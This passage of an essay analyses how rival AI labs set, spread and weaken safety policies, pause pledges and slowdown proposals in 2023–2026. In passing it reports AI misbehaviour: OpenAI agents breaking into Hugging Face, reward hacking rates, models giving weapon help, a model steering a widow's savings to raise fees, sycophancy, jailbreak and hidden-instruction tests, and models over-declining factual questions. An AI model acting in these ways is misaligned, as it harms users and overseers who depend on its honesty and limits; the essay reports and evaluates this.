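Competition law is a further obstacle. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. They built their case from the companies' public statements. A lab can usually decide on its own to stop developing something, but the Charter expects OpenAI to make an agreement with the rival it is helping, which would be an obvious target for such a lawsuit.

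It isn't clear that OpenAI still stands by the clause. Altman left it out of the principles he published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, goes too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later, and Altman did write that OpenAI might need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But he didn't promise to let anyone else win. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to explain what it had done to prepare for using it.

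### How safety policies spread

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. These policies have spread further than any other norm the safety community helped to create, and the community's personal ties were important at the start. In May 2023, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits published a joint proposal for testing AI models for extreme risks. According to Kahn, it listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. The researchers also proposed that outside experts assess each model before release and that labs share the results with regulators and one another.

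Anthropic published the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It credited the idea to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. ARC Evals was then part of a research centre that Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. It published its own general proposal a week after Anthropic's policy.

The dates of the other policies suggest that governments prompted them. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and asked leading companies to describe their safety policies beforehand. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety policies before the Paris summit in February 2025.

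| Organisation | First policy | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley |
| METR, as ARC Evals (general proposal) | 26 September 2023 | Five weeks before Bletchley |
| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) | 18 December 2023 | Six weeks after Bletchley |
| Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework) | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | A week before Paris |
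| xAI (draft) | 10 February 2025 | The day Paris opened |

Meta and xAI could have published at any time in the preceding sixteen months but waited until the deadline, which suggests that admiration for Anthropic wasn't what persuaded them.

Personal ties better explain what the companies wrote. All the policies have the same basic structure, in which the company chooses a dangerous capability, tests for it, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic named its "AI Safety Levels" after the safety levels of biological laboratories. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical, and DeepMind used the term "Critical Capability Levels".

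The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all covered AI that could act or improve itself without people, which was the safety community's main fear. xAI's policy did too. Its founder had helped fund the community, and its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, ran a non-profit devoted to catastrophic risk. Meta had the fewest ties to the community, and its first policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

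The safety community therefore seems to have supplied the ideas, while governments got companies outside its circle to adopt them. The British government used a version of the community's vocabulary when it asked companies about "responsible capability scaling". The policies then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This is probably the strongest evidence that one lab's example can change the whole industry.

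Some people in the community were never impressed by the example. Oliver Habryka objected that the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" implied that companies could scale responsibly and would keep scaling by default. Christiano thought Anthropic's policy meaningfully reduced risk because it made a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready. But he also said that voluntary promises were no substitute for regulation, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would offer.

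### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy was potentially expensive because it could require a pause. Under the 2023 version, the company had to have the right safeguards ready before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety fell behind.

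This pledge had an exception from the start, for an emergency in which somebody like a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. The press usually calls the pledge unconditional, and it was compared with what followed. In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader exception. If another leading developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the American government to act.

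On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge altogether. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

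Anthropic gave several reasons:

- A pause by one company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as it wrote in a passage quoted by Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. It had also hoped that the industry would come to agree about the risks, which hadn't happened.
- It faced "heightened competition" and too little regulation, according to a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that one-sided promises made no sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".
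- A single trigger was too rigid. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who compared the old rule to tying oneself to the mast.

Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions easier for outsiders to judge. The risk reports may well make them easier to judge, because a company that explains the dangers of its models in detail gives critics more information than one that only promises to pause at some future date.

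But the image of the mast weakens the argument of the board member who used it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. A pledge to pause is likewise useful only if it holds when pausing looks unattractive, and competition is the most predictable reason it would. Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI change under competitive pressure, so they had good reason to expect such pressure themselves.

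The argument about pausing alone is more serious. In the racing model, cutting precautions to beat a rival does good only if the rival is reckless. Anthropic's reasoning therefore depends on how reckless its competitors are, and the company has a commercial interest in believing that they are reckless.

A selfish leader in the racing model would also make a pause depend on its lead, if it knew how close its rivals were. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, such a leader takes only a fifth of full precautions. The original pledge was valuable because it committed Anthropic to more caution than its lead would justify. Without that pledge, Anthropic may behave more as the model predicts any competitor would.

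The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. He reports that others ask why any company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic and fifteen other companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits.

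Anthropic's changelog lists four versions of the policy in the twenty months to May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Some of the changes may be minor, but a rule that a company can rewrite almost monthly doesn't constrain it very much.

### Permission to match a careless rival

Before Anthropic dropped its pledge, other labs had said that their safeguards might depend on what competitors did. In February 2025 Google wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if other companies had similar ones, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar exception in October 2024, so three leading labs made such allowances within about six months. They may have done so independently,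 but exceptions seem to spread between labs as easily as safeguards do.

Meta got a similar result by defining danger narrowly. Its limits depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a capability that a rival had already made available might not count.

These clauses make some sense. If anybody can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, the public gains little when a second company refuses to give them. But when several companies have such clauses, one company's carelessness allows the others to relax their rules. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 41%.

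OpenAI put limits on its clause. Before using it, the company would have to confirm that the danger had changed and say publicly that it was adjusting its safeguards. It would also have to keep them more protective than its rival's. If OpenAI followed these rules, it could not simply copy the company with the weakest safeguards, but nobody outside OpenAI can make it follow them.

### Restraint when it costs something

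The kinds of restraint that interfere least with the labs' business have lasted best. The labs still test for dangerous capabilities, publish policies and delay releases for a while. But Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI has never had to honour its promise to step aside. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, similarly concludes that the leading companies choose money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure.

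She also cites figures that show how much more a company now has to lose. In spring 2022, Anthropic had no public product. For the first nine months of 2026, it reported revenue of $33.2 billion, about $3.7 billion a month, though it still made an operating loss. A pause in training wouldn't stop those sales at once, but customers might leave if a rival's next model were better.

Money doesn't fully explain the labs' behaviour, however. In February 2026, around the time it dropped its pledge, Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes. Desmarais reports that the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic thus accepted a heavy cost over a principle. OpenAI, the rival with which it shared so much history, took its place, signing a deal with the military on 28 February.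 Some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, so the refusal may also have brought Anthropic business.

OpenAI has held back too. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its questions had caused delays at other times. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which reports his testimony, calls it encouraging but notes that OpenAI hasn't explained when or why these delays happened. It is therefore hard to tell whether OpenAI gave up anything by delaying.

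OpenAI's largest pauses came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to work out the necessary safeguards before a model reached the "critical" level of danger, and to stop further development when one did. It paused some training and evaluation as its new model, Astra, approached the critical level for cyberattacks. But it restarted its largest training run on 28 August and then declared Astra critical without updating the framework. Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. The written rule seems to have helped cause a pause, but the pause ended before the new rules were ready.

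OpenAI paused again in September. It later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and complained that it didn't know whether other labs followed comparable standards. If that is true, the labs still had no reliable way to know how careful the others were, despite years of shared ideas, friends and former colleagues.

Political pressure has since led OpenAI to accept more outside scrutiny, though only after a serious accident and an accord with the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, which helped invent frontier safety policies, and three other organisations will get deep access to OpenAI's models, training data and staff. OpenAI said that this also supported its commitments under the accord.

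Laws may make it harder for companies to break their promises, but they can also give companies a reason to promise less. Under California's SB 53, a company can face penalties for failing to follow its own published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the Preparedness Framework in several ways. It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases rather than those it uses internally, says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and leaves out the duty to stop development when a model becomes critically dangerous.

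## Do these rivals cooperate more than other competitors?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate on safety testing and security, where sharing gives away little competitive advantage. Competitors in other industries do the same. American banks have pooled warnings about cyberattacks since 1999. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that sends engineers, some from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. Most of those operators served separate regions, so they had little business to lose by helping one another. If a shared background makes the AI labs cooperate more than other competitors, it should show in dealings where one lab could lose business to another.

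### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, an exercise OpenAI (2025) called the first of its kind. Each company relaxed some of the filters that normally surround its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings before both published their findings on 27 August.

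Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half. They mostly used an automated auditor:

1. The auditor, a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, started from one of 250 prompts and invented a situation, such as a financial adviser's office or a city's water system.
2. It played the other people in the scene and talked to the model under test. The scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.
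3. Claude Opus 4 scored each conversation for bad behaviour, in nearly all cases without knowing whose model it was reading.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with making drugs or bombs and planning attacks, usually after a simple request. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 proposed putting 55% of a retired widow's money into shares, leveraged funds and cryptocurrency, which would have roughly tripled her adviser's fees. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's own models. It was also the only one of the six models that didn't struggle with sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

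In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the best at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting tricks designed to get round their safety training. On difficult factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoids errors but makes a model less useful.

Both companies published results that made a competitor look good and their own products look bad. Few firms in any industry do that voluntarily, so this is the best example of unusual cooperation between the labs. But they gave up little by doing it. All the models were already on sale, and Anthropic's tests did not use the private reasoning text that OpenAI's models produce. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and could say it had already improved on several of the faults. Neither company learned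 anything about the other's unreleased models, which matter most in a race.

Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI suggested ways to make future rounds easier, but a single round is weak evidence that they cooperate regularly.

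### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards, threats to the models or from their misuse, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm.

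The members keep most of this information among themselves, so outsiders can't tell how much they share or how quickly. They do have a selfish reason to share it, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had no roots in the safety community when they joined the forum. The community's ideas may have influenced what the forum counts as a dangerous capability, but the forum's members didn't need to share a worldview to see the point of exchanging warnings. Companies didn't need a shared worldview to back an appeal in late 2026 either. Zvi's *AI #197* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. The American government joined the appeal too, and all eight companies would suffer if the old encryption failed.

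### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to ending their rivalry in the days after OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Press reports at the time said the directors had asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and to consider merging the two companies, and that he declined.

Ilya Sutskever, who was an OpenAI director that weekend, described a call with Anthropic's leaders in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. The call was about a merger in which they would take over OpenAI. He didn't know which side had approached the other. He said that he had been very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors had been much more supportive, and that it went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley,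 later testified at the trial about the decision to fire Altman.

Personal ties probably helped make the talks possible. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. They shared many of the Amodeis' concerns about AI, and Sutskever had worked with both Amodeis for years. Pepsi's board, by comparison, would be very unlikely to offer the company to Coca-Cola within two days of dismissing its chief executive.

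A merger could have undone the split of 2021. In the five-team example from the racing model, going back to four teams would lower the chance of disaster from 60% to 50%. But this assumes OpenAI's staff would have accepted the merger. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. If they had left, Microsoft would have had a new lab with most of OpenAI's people, and there would still have been five teams.

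A merger also faced practical obstacles. Amazon and Google had recently agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft. By 2023 a few directors who trusted one another could start merger talks, but they could hardly complete a merger without the consent of the staff and three of the world's largest companies.

### Grades for safety

If the safety community made DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic more careful, they should do better on safety than comparable companies with weaker ties to the community. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) allows a rough comparison. It covers nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give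 each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall grade.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall score (A = 4.0) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
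| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The three labs average 2.32, while Meta and xAI average 0.99. The three also lead Meta and xAI in every area, so they would average higher however the institute weighted the areas.

The gap still doesn't show that the community caused the difference. The Future of Life Institute belongs to the community, and its index gives marks for things the community values, such as a published strategy for surviving superintelligence and support for outside safety researchers. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire. xAI had answered before but didn't this time, which may have lowered its marks on other indicators too, because the graders had less to read. Favouritism seems a less likely explanation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder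 of the institute, led Anthropic's first funding round, but Musk was one of the institute's early donors and his company, xAI, still got a failing grade.

xAI's grade is also a problem for any simple story about the community. Musk had helped fund its work, and xAI took safety advice from Dan Hendrycks. Yet xAI scored below Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese company Z.ai, neither of which has comparable ties. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without becoming part of the community. Such ties are evidently neither enough to make a company careful nor necessary for it to improve.

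Companies with the most capable models may also score better because they encounter dangerous capabilities first and because regulators and large customers watch them most closely. The ranking would then be much the same even if the AI safety community had never influenced the three labs.

Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. Zvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If Amodei is right, labs copy one another's safety practices partly because they compete for researchers who care about safety, and this would happen even if their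 leaders couldn't stand each other. The AI safety community trained or persuaded many of those researchers, so it may have contributed to this copying.

A different set of tests gives more mixed results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises findings that the start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026 on how AI models behave as agents. One test measured reward hacking, meaning getting a good score without doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's two leading models in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. But Google's larger models were the best at resisting instructions that attackers hid in material the models had to read. Gray Swan says that it controls its own findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs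 OpenAI's safety and security committee.

The index found no such gap in pledges to pause if models became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the labs' voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a durable replacement.

### The appeals to slow down

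By early July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these statements applied only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Nobody offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause.

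The appeals became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and lab employees published a letter. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that week because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

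On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that safety work could keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* sets out his three steps:

- Frontier labs should host outside evaluators who have continuing access much like an employee's and are free to publish what they find.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in capabilities.
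- Governments should seek a worldwide agreement, above all with China, that takes account of the risk of secret cheating.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Hassabis and Musk approved of the essay. Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary. The split roughly follows the boundary of the AI safety community. The leaders who supported Amodei had known its arguments for at least ten years, while Zuckerberg had paid them the least attention.

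Their companies kept releasing models as before. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra nine days before the essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after it, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month. The companies had probably started training these models months earlier, so it would be unfair to infer hypocrisy from the dates alone. A decision to slow down would first affect what they trained next.

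### What they had done by December

Anthropic did the most. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and described what the company had already done voluntarily. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports the main measures:

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
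- It would not use a newly trained model for research on more capable successors for the first 14 days.
- It moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse, and that the 14-day rule exempts safety research. The pause came only after Anthropic had released another leading model, Claude Fable 5.2. The company also went public in November.

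Anthropic's 14-day rule deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If a new model starts work on its successor immediately, people have little time to find the new model's flaws. Under the rule, researchers must use an older model while they study the new one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra (about eleven weeks). Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a fifth of that time.

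OpenAI paused training in September after its own security failures, but released two new GPT-6.2 models in November. It also let in outside evaluators, whom Zvi calls "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*. This suggests OpenAI only partly kept its promise.

OpenAI also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the measure could help the industry pace itself. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Labs that want to limit how fast they progress need a common measure of progress, and OpenAI revealed information about its own progress by publishing these figures. But different companies' figures are comparable only if they test on the same text in the same way.

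Google seems to have slowed least. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which is what worried Amodei.

Two and a half months after the essay, Anthropic had delayed its next training run, another lab had given evaluators partial access, and a third was releasing models quickly. Companies had matched one another on access for evaluators, which doesn't require them to fall behind, but neither OpenAI nor Google had announced a delay to match Anthropic's.

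### Norms, accidents or elections?

The labs had other reasons to become more cautious in 2026. Accidents best explain OpenAI's conduct. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had said that it favoured having the option to pause, but it paused only afterwards. The break-in also affected competitors, since Amodei used it to argue that the whole industry had to slow down. Shared ideas probably helped people see the break-in as a warning about loss of control rather than an ordinary security failure.

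New laws also looked more likely after the congressional elections of November 2026. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and four in five Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI down. But Trump opposed binding rules, and overriding his veto would take every Democrat plus about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A company could reasonably expect some new law without expecting a strict one.

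Anthropic had an interest in what such a law would require. Amodei proposed rules that resembled stronger versions of several things his company already did, and a legal waiting period would impose the same delay on Google and OpenAI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that rules of this kind let the leading labs write the law and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but didn't address how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

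Comparing the companies helps to separate these causes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all faced the same Congress and had seen the same accident. Only Anthropic said it had delayed a major training run without an incident of its own. Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay. Law and accidents can't fully explain the difference, so Anthropic's founders' beliefs and the people it hired probably contributed.

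Even this conclusion is tentative, because Anthropic is the only source for its reasons, and outsiders can't tell a delay for safety from a delay because the chips or data weren't ready. Waiting also carried little risk for the company, which had just released a leading model and sold shares to the public. Google still released four models, even though DeepMind's founders had worried about AGI since 2010. The norm seems to have affected one company strongly, rather than the three labs as a group.

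Critics inside and outside the community were not satisfied. Zvi argues that Anthropic sets an example of responsibility by racing towards superintelligence, which makes others race too. He points out that Amodei accepts that a company can set such an example from second place. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, said technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

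### "Between me and Demis"

Amodei has suggested that the American labs could agree to slow down if China weren't in the race. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, slowing down would be "a question between me and Demis", and that he was very confident the two of them could work it out. Scott Alexander quoted the remark during his argument with Bensinger.

The remark is some of the clearest evidence that some heads of rival labs trust each other personally. In terms of the racing model, it suggests low enmity between Anthropic and DeepMind. Amodei seems to believe that Hassabis would slow down if he did, and in Fudenberg and Koh's work that expectation can be enough to make slowing down worthwhile for both.

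But Amodei left out Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, any of whom could undo an agreement between him and Hassabis. His own company began with a loss of trust in Altman. He also assumed that Hassabis could speak for Google. Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026, and his friendship with Amodei isn't much use if he can no longer decide how fast Google moves. Google's releases that autumn suggest that his approval of a slower pace did not commit the company to one.

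The figures that Freedom Bunker attributes to Amodei's second essay suggest that American labs limit one another more than China does. American labs are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead over another American lab, but about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. China still limits what the labs can do. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't.

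If the American labs trusted one another as much as Amodei's remark implies, they could all have delayed by six weeks and stayed well ahead of China. Only Anthropic announced such a delay, which suggests that competition among the American companies was a large part of the problem.

### When slowing down together is illegal

The labs also have a legal reason not to make such an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether it did any good. A promise by several labs to delay better models could look very much like an agreement to limit production.

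Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price because, it said, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978. It held that competitors can't justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself endangers the public, and that anyone who wants an exemption for their industry should ask Congress.

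Amodei wrote in September that governments might have to arrange talks between companies and grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. Consumers filed a lawsuit that month over an alleged pact, which shows that public statements are enough to start a case. The lawsuit may fail, because companies that independently decide to do the same thing haven't made an agreement. But it gives a lab's lawyers a reason to object when the lab's chief executive praises a rival's proposal to slow down.

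The law therefore allows weaker kinds of cooperation more easily than stronger ones. Labs can test each other's released models, warn each other about attacks, or each invite outside evaluators in. They take a much greater legal risk if they agree not to train larger models before a certain date, the kind of promise that would do most to slow a race. The absence of such a promise is weak evidence that the labs don't want one. The fact that so few of them slowed down alone is stronger evidence, because Google could have delayed a model without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did.
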